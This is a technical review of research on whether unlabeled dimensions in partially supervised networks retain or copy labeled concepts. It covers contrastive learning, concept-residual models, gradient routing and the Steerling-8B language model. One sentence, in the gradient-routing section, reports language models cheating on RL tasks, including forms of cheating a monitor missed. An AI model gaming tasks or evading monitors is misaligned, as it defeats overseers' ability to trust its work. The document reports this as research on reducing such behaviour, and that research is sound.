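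### When the subclasses disappear

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found much greater losses with a different objective, supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart. They used it to train a ResNet-18 with the 20 official CIFAR-100 groups as labels, then tested how well a linear probe could identify the 100 original classes.

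Accuracy on the original classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 labeled groups did not drop. The network therefore learned many of the unlabeled distinctions and later lost them.

| | Yang and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | ordinary classification | supervised contrastive |
| Merged classes | 5 arbitrary pairs | 20 groups of similar classes |
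| Longer training | subclasses still visible after 1,000 epochs | subclass accuracy falls after about 200 |
| Best possible accuracy from the merged label alone | 50% | 20% |
| Subclass accuracy on new images | over 93% | 26.1% |

The contrastive loss may not explain all of the difference, because the two studies also merged very different classes. Yang and colleagues' results on the official groups suggest that the similarity of the merged classes explains part of it. Training a contrastive network on arbitrary pairs would help show how much the loss contributes.

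Xue and colleagues also analyzed a linear model in which each image has a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not) and a background. They proved that every solution that minimizes the contrastive loss collapses each class on the training images, but that some of these solutions still separate fluffy animals from the others in new images. The solution with the smallest weights does not, so they conjecture that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions causes subclasses to be lost.

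To fix this, they added an *unsupervised* contrastive loss, which pulls together two altered copies of the same image and pushes different images apart. A network trained this way has to keep whatever distinguishes one dog from another. When this loss made up 20% of the total, accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%.

The unsupervised loss can also leave out useful information, because a small representation may fill up with whatever distinguishes images most easily. Xue and colleagues added a random bit to each CIFAR-100 image as an easy but useless feature and trained networks without labels. Accuracy on the 100 classes was 11.7% for the narrowest network and 38.5% for one 32 times as wide. If the image alterations used in training disturb the class feature but leave the background intact, the simplest solution can ignore the class however large the representation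 is.

### A large model trained on species names

A much larger experiment suggests that supervision preserves unlabeled information. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) further trained a pretrained image model on 214 million photographs of living things, using contrastive learning to match each picture to its scientific name, common name and place in the taxonomy. These labels cover about 952,000 taxa but don't include an animal's age or sex.

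As the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million images, the models became better at recognizing a species from adult photographs after a classifier had seen only juveniles, and also better at telling juveniles from adults. The same happened with males and females. Species training made life stages easier to separate than they had been in the pretrained model, so it did more than preserve information that was already there.

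Gu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about small variations $\delta$ around the representation of a species $s$. If the species are well separated, the relevant part of the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_k w_k(\mu_k\cdot\delta)^2 - (\mu_s\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the typical representation of species $k$, and $w_k$ is larger for species that resemble $s$. A variation perpendicular to all the $\mu_k$ contributes nothing, so the model can keep the difference between juveniles and adults without confusing species. The measured variations did become closer to perpendicular as the data grew.

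The theorem shows that the loss allows such information to survive, but not that the loss requires it to. The theorem's condition also can't hold exactly for the whole data set, because 952,000 species representations would span the entire space, which has far fewer dimensions, and leave no perpendicular directions. The condition could still hold approximately for the species that the model is most likely to confuse.

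The number of labels may explain why these results differ from Xue and colleagues'. Recognizing hundreds of thousands of species takes much more visual detail than sorting images into 20 groups. But Gu and colleagues also trained on 26 million ordinary captioned images, and some captions could have mentioned chicks or males. In a smaller test, replacing the contrastive loss with ordinary classification made results worse on every benchmark. However, a classifier with 952,000 outputs is hard to train, so this comparison doesn't show that contrastive learning preserves information better in general.

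### Which directions an extra loss changes

All of these networks learned mainly from one kind of label. For losses added to a main task, reinforcement learning offers a theory of *auxiliary tasks*. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study an agent that predicts its future rewards. Its representation is a table $\Phi$ with one row of features for each state of its environment, and its prediction is $\Phi w$ for some weight vector $w$. Training changes the table by

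$$\partial_t \Phi = \alpha\,(\text{prediction error})\,w^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. One task can therefore move each row only along $w$. The same is true of a linear concept head. With a single glasses label, the gradient at the hidden layer points along the head's weight vector, and ten such heads can directly change at most ten directions, though shared weights can still affect the rest.

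As the number of tasks grows, their weight vectors cover every direction. Lyle and Rowland analyze the limit of infinitely many predictions with random, fixed weights. Each prediction target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state. If the agent receives no reward, the table then follows

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0,$$

where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between states and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. A pattern across states with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $t = 10$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ falls to 37% of its original size, while one with $\lambda = 0.5$ falls to 0.4%. Patterns that change slowly as the agent moves around come to dominate, but only because the others disappear faster. Eventually the whole representation shrinks to zero.

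Predicting randomly generated rewards prevents this collapse. The random targets keep supplying a training signal, so under the same assumptions the representation settles at a nonzero value that favors slowly changing patterns. In Lyle and Rowland's Atari tests, agents with random prediction tasks generally did well in games where rewards were rare, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Training on more tasks doesn't always add information to the representation. If the agent predicts rewards for several different strategies, then according to the theory, the representation develops as if there were one task, the average of them all. Initializing the tasks' weights in perpendicular subspaces avoids this. Partial supervision does something similar when it gives each concept its own dimension.

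The theory depends heavily on fixed weights. When the researchers let the weights change in a small grid world, a feature first resembled a slowly changing pattern but later converged to a rapidly alternating one. Concept labels come from people rather than from the network's own estimates, so the analysis of many tasks doesn't apply directly to them.

### Reconstructing the input or predicting a label

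The main task probably matters more than the concept loss for what survives. If an autoencoder rebuilds every image $x$ exactly from its representation $z$, then for any concept $u$,

$$I(z;u) = I(x;u).$$

The representation has to contain everything visible in the image, whether or not it is labeled. A network that only predicts a yes-or-no glasses label, however, could represent that label with a single bit and nothing else.

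Knowing that hair color is encoded somewhere is of limited help to anyone who wants to interpret the network, since it could still be mixed with other features or leak into the glasses dimension. Real autoencoders also reconstruct images imperfectly, and pixel error gives little weight to small details, even ones a user cares about. If an earring covers 0.2% of a face image with pixel values between 0 and 1, leaving it out raises the mean squared error by at most 0.002.

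Pinchaud (2012), in *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*, compared supervised and unsupervised training on handwritten digits labeled only as odd or even. The unsupervised networks were stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to model the images themselves. Pinchaud estimated how many separate groups of units, or "views", carried information about the label. For example, if 40 of the 784 units were typically enough to carry this information, there would be about 20 views.

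The unsupervised networks kept many views, though fewer in deeper layers, while a supervised network appeared to keep only one. This supports the contrast between the two kinds of training, but the comparison measures repeated information about the *labeled* property. It doesn't directly show whether the networks preserved unlabeled properties, such as a digit's slant.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) adds an autoencoder for each class to supervised contrastive learning, along with a loss that spreads out the images within a class. Rebuilding individual images requires information about the differences that the class label ignores.

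## Whether the remaining dimensions copy the supervised concept

An autoencoder that reconstructs every detail of a face has to encode the glasses somewhere, and may encode them twice. Suppose $z_2$ matches the glasses label, but $z_3$ to $z_{10}$ also encode whether the person wears glasses. Deleting $z_2$ then won't remove the information about glasses, and changing $z_2$ to add glasses to a picture may have no effect.

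### Why training leaves copies

The concept loss penalizes $z_2$ for differing from the label, and the reconstruction loss penalizes the model when the decoder lacks the information to reconstruct the input. Neither loss increases if the remaining dimensions also encode the label.

Gradient descent also tends to use every copy available. Suppose an output should be 1 for faces with glasses and is a weighted sum of the labeled dimension and one copy. Both equal 1 for these faces, and both weights start at zero. The weights receive identical gradients, so each rises to 0.5, and switching off the labeled dimension then lowers the output only to 0.5. If the copy equals 3 instead of 1, its weight grows three times as fast, and it supplies 90% of the output. A wide remainder has room for many copies, and with 19 copies of value 1, the labeled dimension would control 5% of the output.

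### The degenerate solution and the shortcut problem

Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016) described an extreme case in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*. They split an image's code into a specified part, for the identity of a digit, face or cartoon character, and an unspecified part, for things like pose, lighting and handwriting style. They pointed out that the unspecified part could carry all the information and the decoder could then ignore the specified part, which they called a degenerate solution.

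In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) named the same failure the *shortcut problem* and examined how it depends on the number of dimensions. They rendered about 3,000 cars from 24 viewpoints each and labeled only which pictures showed the same car. The code had 1,024 dimensions for the car and a separate part for the viewpoint. To test the split, they combined the car part of one picture with the viewpoint part of another. This worked best when the viewpoint part had two dimensions and got worse with 16 and 128, as the network stored more of the car in the viewpoint part.

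Narrowing the remainder can therefore prevent it from copying the supervised concept, but not reliably. Two dimensions are enough for an angle around a car, but designers rarely know how many dimensions the unlabeled factors need, and Szabó and colleagues describe the search for the right width as slow trial and error. If the remainder is too narrow, it loses information that the decoder needs. Even a narrow remainder can still copy the concept, because without noise a single real number can hold any amount of information in its decimals.

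Both groups preferred *adversarial training*, which adds a second network called a discriminator. The decoder receives the unspecified part of picture A and the specified part of picture B, and the discriminator classifies whether the resulting picture could show B's identity. If the decoder took the identity from the unspecified part, it would output A instead, and the discriminator would learn to reject the picture. With the discriminator, the quality of Szabó and colleagues' combined pictures no longer depended on the width of the viewpoint part.

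### Reference ambiguity

The meaning of the remaining dimensions can depend on the label even when they contain no copy of it. Szabó and colleagues call this *reference ambiguity*. Suppose there are two types of car, and all viewing angles are equally common. An encoder could store the angle $v$ for the first type and $-v$ for the second. The stored angle has the same distribution for both types, so you cannot infer the type from it. The decoder is also given the type, so it can undo the reversal and reconstruct the image perfectly. But if someone combines the stored angle of a car seen from 30 degrees to the left with the other type, the decoder draws the new car from 30 degrees to the right.

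This is the same kind of failure as the colored dot whose position turned with its hue. Szabó and colleagues proved that their labels can't rule it out whenever at least two values of the unlabeled factor are equally likely. They didn't see it in experiments with cars on a white background, but they did when they put photographs behind the cars. Even then, most viewpoint transfers came out right.

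### What fresh classifiers found after adversarial training

The discriminators in these two papers took only images as input. A decoder can produce images that pass them by ignoring the identity information in the unspecified part, and training then does little to make the encoder remove that information.

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders*, tested this by training new two-layer classifiers on the unspecified part alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on test images for the smaller of the paper's two code sizes.

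| Data set | Guessing | Szabó and colleagues' model | Mathieu and colleagues' model | Jha and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 10% | 96.1% | 66.8% | 17.6% |
| Cartoon characters (10 body types) | about 10% | 99.6% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Rendered objects (15) | about 7% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 57.2% |

Szabó and colleagues' model kept a nearly complete copy of the identity, but it still produced convincing pictures when it combined parts of two images, because the decoder had learned to ignore the copy. Intervening on the specified part would therefore have revealed no problem.

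Mathieu and colleagues had run similar classifiers and found error rates within one percentage point of guessing on three data sets. One of these was the cartoon characters, where Jha and colleagues also found almost no trace of the supervised concept. The digits and the rendered objects were not among the three, so a result near guessing on one kind of image is poor evidence about another.

Mathieu and colleagues' model probably did better than Szabó and colleagues' because its unspecified part is variational. The penalty that pulls this part toward the prior grows with the information stored in it, and a second copy of a digit's identity can add as much as $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. The specified part has no such penalty, so training favors storing the digit's identity only there, but this pressure is evidently not always strong enough to remove the copy.

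Jha and colleagues trained the encoder more directly against copying. They drew a random unspecified code, decoded it with the specified codes of two different images, and encoded the two resulting images. The new unspecified codes should match, since both images were decoded from the same unspecified code. If the encoder stores identity in the unspecified code, the two will differ, and a loss term penalizes the difference. This removed most of the copied information for digits, but for the rendered objects, identity could still be predicted from the unspecified code 57% of the time, eight times the rate for guessing.

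### Concept-residual models

The same problem arises in concept bottlenecks with a side channel, which Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) call *concept-residual models*. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, they measured how much the predictor relied on the concepts and how much on the side channel. During training, the predictor received the true concepts and the side channel. At test time, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones or with those of another random image, or they left the concepts alone and randomized the side channel.

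For bird species, where the concepts determine the answer, the accuracies were:

| Model | No change | True concepts | Another bird's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Decorrelated | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitened | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

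The model with a plain side channel still named the right species 75% of the time when given another bird's attributes, so its side channel must have contained most of the information in the concepts. A model with such a copy can still pass the usual test, which checks whether accuracy improves when people correct its concepts. This model's accuracy rose from 79% to 93% with true concepts. The whitened model and the one with a mutual-information penalty both reached 96% with true concepts, but their results differed greatly with wrong ones.

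The result also fits poorly with Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis that simplicity bias keeps copies out of the side channel when training inserts the true concepts. Here training always inserted the true concepts, which were nearly sufficient on their own, but the predictor still relied on the side channel. But the two training procedures differ in other ways, so someone should run the wrong-concept test on models trained with the intervention loss.

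The three remedies work as follows.

*Decorrelation*, or an orthogonality loss, penalizes the squared covariances between concepts and side-channel units. It is much like Cheung and colleagues' penalty and misses nonlinear copies for the same reason. The published formula also sums only over pairs with $i \neq j$, so it doesn't penalize correlation between, for example, concept 5 and side-channel unit 5. That restriction makes sense for correlations within one set of units, but here the two indices refer to different sets.

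*Whitening* transforms the concepts and side channel together so that every unit has variance 1 and no two units correlate. It can leave nonlinear copies of the concepts in the side channel, and it removes correlations between the concepts themselves, even though those correlations may be real. Zabounidis and colleagues whiten in small steps and suggest stopping after about two, because more can make training unstable.

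The *mutual-information penalty* can detect nonlinear copies. An auxiliary network $q$ learns to predict the side channel $r$ from the concepts $c$, and the main network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big].$$

The first average pairs each image's side channel with its own concepts, and the second pairs it with another image's. If the side channel is independent of the concepts, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero. The estimate's accuracy depends on $q$, so a copy that $q$ can't model adds nothing to the penalty.

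In a second experiment, the answer was one of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and the concept was that class's official group of five. Ideally, the side channel would encode only which of the five classes is correct. Given a random group, such a model would be at most 5% accurate, because the random group is right one time in 20. With random groups, the plain, decorrelated and whitened models all stayed at 59% accuracy, almost the same as before, while the mutual-information model fell to 8%, close to the ideal. With the true group, the mutual-information model reached 83%, compared with 68–73% for the others.

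Accuracy also depended on the width of the side channel. With true groups, the plain and decorrelated models peaked at about two side-channel dimensions, while the mutual-information model kept improving as the side channel grew. The penalty is less useful when the concept labels are poor. On bird data with noisy attribute labels, it lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%, and Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that separation only did harm in this case.

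### Gradient routing

The remedies so far change the loss or the architecture. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead control which parts of a network each training example can change. Let $h$ be a vector of activations and $m$ a mask of ones and zeros that depends on the example's label. Gradient routing replaces $h$ with

$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \operatorname{stop}(h),$$

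where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\operatorname{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but counts as a constant when the network computes gradients. Since $h' = h$, the network's output doesn't change. But the error signal passes back only through the activations whose mask is 1, so only the weights behind those activations learn from the example.

In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and 5–9 to the bottom 16. They also penalized the absolute size of every number in the code (an L1 penalty) and correlations between the halves. To check the split, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the bottom half alone, without letting this training affect the encoder. The table shows this decoder's average pixel error.

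| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, and trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first row shows a clean split, in which the new decoder drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Neither routing nor the penalties achieved this alone, partly because controlling which examples train a region doesn't control which inputs activate it. In the last row, an encoder trained only on the digits 5–9 encoded 0–4 just as well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

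Routing applies only to the reconstruction loss. When the input is a 3, no gradient from that loss passes through the bottom half, but the L1 penalty still applies to every nonzero value there. Training therefore pushes the bottom half toward zero for that digit.

One variant, closer to partial supervision, confined the digits 5–9 to the bottom half of the code but let 0–4 train all of it. With a stronger L1 penalty on the bottom half, the errors were 0.23 and 0.13, a noticeably weaker split. Cloud and colleagues also split a CIFAR-100 photo classifier by class, but this made it considerably less accurate, which they attribute to the routing. They call the separation of digits "unnatural", and the clean result depended on well-chosen settings. A related project, *creating interpretable latent spaces with gradient routing*, produced a digit autoencoder with ten latent dimensions, one for each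 digit, that users can adjust with sliders.

### Absorption

Routing would be much less useful if every example of a concept needed a label, because the rest of the network could learn the concept from the unlabeled examples. Cloud and colleagues conjecture that a reserved region also takes over much of the learning from unlabeled examples, an effect they call *absorption*. Training on labeled examples first builds features for the concept in the reserved region. These features also activate on unlabeled examples and reduce the network's errors there, which leaves the other parts with less to learn.

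In the weighted sum from earlier, the final split depends on the starting weights. If both weights start at zero, the reserved region and the copy each end up contributing half of the output. If routing has already raised the reserved region's weight to 0.9, the two weights split the remaining error of 0.1 equally and end at 0.95 and 0.05. Deleting the reserved region then removes 95% of the output instead of 50%.

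Cloud and colleagues tested whether the remaining dimensions copy the supervised concept in a small language model trained on children's stories. They added neurons for the 20% of stories that mention forests or trees, routed selected words from the labeled forest stories to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the forest stories had no label, deleting the neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labeled ones out of the training data did. The model also got worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much data they routed.

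A comparison with another modular design supports their explanation. That design had one module for forest stories and another for all other stories, and only one was active at a time. Unlabeled forest stories went through the module for other stories, so the forest module could not reduce the errors on them. Deleting the forest module removed the model's ability to handle forest stories only when every forest story had a label.

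A reserved region can also absorb more than the supervised concept. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a reserved region. Deleting the region raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology texts and about 1.9 on ordinary web text, so the region evidently held far more than virology. Brief retraining repaired most of the damage. Even after the model had also trained on two virology documents, its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology texts, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

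They also routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model. Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento were among the words most aligned with that dimension, though none of them was labeled. As with red and orange, this may only mean that an existing cluster moved to the assigned place.

### Routing with missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. It reserves one attention head and 64 other units in each layer of a language model, and treats the training data in three ways:

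- Examples labeled as the target concept can update only the reserved weights.
- Examples labeled as free of the concept run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled examples train the whole network normally.

The second rule addresses the damage that deletion caused in the earlier experiments. The method also masks the gradients of the weights, because masking activations, as Cloud and colleagues did, still lets target examples change some weights outside the reserved region.

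Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of what the unlabeled text could have taught had reached the rest of the network. The figure stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. It was lower in larger models, though none tested was larger than this one. The figure is 100% by definition for a model trained without the labeled Spanish.

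Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each example would change each part of the network, relative to the size of its weights. Unlabeled Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did. But it changed the rest of the network almost as strongly as English did, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish remained there. They suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size. They took the measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results show absorption once the reserved part exists, not how it develops when labels are missing from the start.

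The best evidence against a hidden copy of the supervised concept comes from retraining. In a model trained on Wikipedia, researchers reserved a region for biology, deleted it, and then trained the whole model on biology again.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
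| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

A model that relearns biology from 13 million tokens probably kept most of that knowledge in some form. The masked model needed as many tokens as a model that had never seen the articles, though this may be partly because it was slightly worse in general. The method required the equivalent of about 5–6% more computing.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found a similar effect for cheating on tasks. In language models with up to 8 billion parameters, routing only the kinds of cheating that a monitor could detect also limited kinds it missed.

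### How to check for a copy

Suppose we test whether the unsupervised dimensions of the face autoencoder copy the glasses label by predicting the label from them on 1,000 new photographs, half of them of people with glasses. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 52% would therefore be consistent with guessing, but 60% would be very unlikely by chance.

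1. Freeze the network and train new probes for glasses on $z_3$ to $z_{10}$, one linear and one nonlinear.
2. Flip $z_2$, leave the remainder alone, and use a separate glasses detector to count how often the decoded picture follows $z_2$.
3. Delete $z_2$ and count how often the decoded faces correctly have or lack glasses.
4. Train a small new decoder on the remainder alone and count again.

The invented figures below show three possible results.

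| Test | No copy | Unused copy | Used copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe on the remainder | 51% | 92% | 92% |
| Picture follows the flipped $z_2$ | 98% | 98% | 35% |
| Glasses correct after deletion, old decoder | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Glasses correct after deletion, new decoder | 51% | 91% | 91% |

Szabó and colleagues' digit model resembles the case in the middle column. An unused copy of the concept hardly matters for editing pictures, but it prevents permanent removal, because a little retraining brings the concept back. Only the first and last tests would reveal the copy.

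The anchored color networks show why the new decoder is worth the trouble. Their latent vectors have length 1, so the other dimensions always determine the size of the red one:

$$z_1^2 = 1 - (z_2^2 + z_3^2 + \dots).$$

If red is a unit vector with $z_1 = 0.95$, projecting out the red direction leaves a vector of length 0.31, while a color perpendicular to red keeps its length of 1. A new decoder could recognize red from the length alone. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, normalization after deletion removes this clue. The paper reports a selectivity of 0.37 for deleting the red dimension without repulsive terms and 0.98 with them, but these scores measure damage to the existing decoder's performance, not whether a new decoder could still recognize red.

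A probe on the remaining dimensions can predict glasses better than chance even if those dimensions don't copy the concept, because age also predicts glasses. The fair baseline is a probe trained on the true values of the unsupervised factors, where labels for them exist. If age and hair color alone predict glasses with 60% accuracy and a probe on the remaining dimensions reaches 61%, those dimensions probably don't copy the concept.

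Reference ambiguity needs its own test, because a remainder can pass all four of these tests even if its meaning depends on the label. One could train a probe for head pose on faces without glasses and apply it to faces with glasses. If the probe mistakes left turns for right turns only on the faces with glasses, the pose dimensions can't be interpreted without knowing $z_2$.

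## Results from language models trained with labeled concepts

Most of the evidence so far comes from image models and small networks. Steerling-8B is a much larger language model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens with labels for tens of thousands of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes it. Guide Labs developed the model and offers a chat platform built on it, so the company is reporting on its own product, and nearly all the figures below are its own.

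### Three parts of a hidden state

Steerling-8B writes text by filling in masked tokens. At each position, a transformer produces a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers, which the model rewrites as a sum:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ comes from 33,732 labeled concepts and $\hat u$ from 101,196 unlabeled ones, which the company calls "discovered" concepts. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. If "investing" has an activation of 0.8, it adds 0.8 times its embedding to $\hat k$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out. A linear layer then gives every possible output token $y$ a score:

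$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Each concept's contribution to the score is therefore exact. But the residual is defined as $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, so in normal use the sum equals $h$. Deleting both sets of concepts and letting the residual absorb the difference would produce exactly the same text. Any language model can be decomposed exactly in this way, using any directions, so exactness alone is not evidence that the model relies on its concepts. The residual also restores the direct path from the hidden state to the output, which was removed in the design described in an earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025).

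A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related worry that a loss aligning activations with labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Training includes some protection against this. It randomly switches off part of the residual, so the model has to predict partly without it. It also sometimes replaces $\hat k$ with a version computed from the true labels, which Guide Labs calls teacher forcing. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly inserts true concepts in image models.

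### Where 33,732 labels came from

A language model first tagged 44 million short chunks of text, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Nearly all the resulting concepts are topics, and about 120 cover tone and references to demographic groups.

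The generated names seem good. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the concept's typical words, giving the generated names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written. The labels on individual chunks are noisier, and an automated judge rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

Each label covers a whole chunk, so the concept loss first combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the chunk's tokens $t$:

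$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t}).$$

Three tokens with activations of 0.5 each give $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, which the loss compares with the label. A missing label officially means "unknown", but the published loss treats it as "absent" and pushes the activation down.

### Losses for the unlabeled part

A reconstruction loss trains $\hat u$ to match what the true labels leave over:

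$$\hat u_{\text{target}} = h - \hat k_{\text{true}}.$$

This formula can itself put labeled concepts into the unlabeled part. If a chunk discusses shopping but lacks the shopping label, nothing is subtracted for shopping, and any trace of it in $h$ becomes part of the target. Even if the label is correct, the difference between tokens that mention shopping and tokens that don't remains in the target, because labels cover whole chunks and the subtracted vector should be the same for every token in a chunk.

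An independence loss works against such copies. For a batch of $B$ tokens and $d$ dimensions, the published formula is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{B-1}{d^2}\sum_{i,j} \operatorname{cov}(\hat u_i, \hat k_j)^2.$$

This is close to Cheung and colleagues' covariance penalty and misses nonlinear copies for the same reason. It also changes only the unlabeled part during pretraining, so it can't remove hidden information from the labeled concepts. Guide Labs argues that linear independence is the right property because the output layer is linear. That is reasonable for adding up contributions, but it doesn't guarantee that deleting a labeled concept removes it from the model.

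### How separate the two parts are

The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of pretraining and then rose sharply, peaking at about 2.7. By then, the model was relying more on its own concept predictions and less on true labels, and training was also masking more of each text. Guide Labs attributes the rise to the combination of these changes, but because they happened together, it's hard to tell how much each contributed. A second training stage of 150 billion tokens, with an added penalty on dependence between the residual and the labeled part, reduced the loss by 19%.

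The company also trained smaller models with the same concepts and used them to predict the results at full size.

| Measure | After pretraining | Final model | Predicted from small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.19 |
| Share of scores from all concepts | 85% | 88% | 92% |
| Match between labeled embeddings and their names (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.87 |

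In the small models, all of these measures improved with more compute, both in diffusion models like Steerling-8B and in ordinary models that predict the next token. The fitted curves explained 50–73% of the variance. Guide Labs concludes that the labeled and unlabeled parts become more disentangled with scale.

The independence loss is weak evidence for that conclusion because it has no fixed scale. Halving every value in both parts would cut the loss to a sixteenth, but their correlation would not change. The loss also depends on batch size and training schedule. According to the company's fit, about 30 times more compute roughly halves the loss in small diffusion models. Switching these models to their final settings at the end of training reduced it by a factor of 3 to 10. A correlation coefficient, or a probe that predicts labeled concepts from $\hat u$, would allow a fairer comparison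 between models of different sizes.

### What share passes through the concepts

The 88% figure combines the labeled and unlabeled concepts. It is the average of

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y| + |\hat u\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

This share counts labeled and unlabeled concepts together. It is 90% if the labeled concepts add 1 to a token's score, the unlabeled concepts add 8 and the residual adds 1. It is also 90% if the labeled concepts add 9, the unlabeled concepts add nothing and the residual adds 1. A person could use the labels to understand much more of the second model than the first, but the paper doesn't report the split between labeled and unlabeled concepts.

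The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the labeled concepts add 10, the unlabeled ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 2, the score is 2, which equals the residual's contribution. But the concepts' share under the formula is 91%.

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This test is more direct, so it is better evidence that the concepts contain most of what the model needs for those benchmarks, but again it doesn't separate the labeled concepts from the others.

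### What happened when the company changed the design

Guide Labs tested several design choices on models with about 1.5 billion parameters.

| Change | Effect on the concepts | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Five unlabeled concepts per labeled one instead of three | none | no gain |
| Unrestricted embeddings for unlabeled concepts | concept share about 90% instead of 80% | none |
| No residual | concept share 100% by construction | HellaSwag accuracy about 31% instead of 36% |
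| True labels phased out completely instead of kept half of the time | name match about 2.6 instead of 3.7 | none |
| True leftover for the unlabeled part phased out completely | slightly higher concept share | slightly worse |

The second row needs some explanation. To save memory, the standard design builds every unlabeled embedding from the same 256 directions:

$$U = AB,$$

where $A$ has 256 columns and $B$ has 256 rows. This makes the embedding table about 15 times smaller in Steerling-8B. But it also means that all 101,196 unlabeled concepts lie in a 256-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, with about 395 concepts per dimension. They can't all be independent, and everything outside that subspace has to go into the labeled part or the residual. This may be why five unlabeled concepts per labeled one did no better than three. The additional concepts had to share the same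 256 dimensions.

The lower accuracy in the third row, from training without a residual, seems to conflict with the small effect of removing the residual from the finished model. Training without a residual is a harsher test, though. The settings stop gradients of the prediction loss from flowing back through the unlabeled concepts, so the residual may also have been an important route for training the transformer. If so, the lower accuracy overstates how much information the residual has to hold.

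The result for true labels is the most relevant to the view that supervised dimensions pick up hidden information. When later training used no true labels, the embeddings of labeled concepts matched their names much less closely, though the model predicted text equally well. The language-modeling loss evidently did little to preserve the human meanings. In Steerling-8B, the second training stage phased out the true labels without reducing the match, so the labels may matter most while the embeddings are forming. None of these measurements directly measures leakage in the labeled activations.

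### What the unlabeled concepts contain

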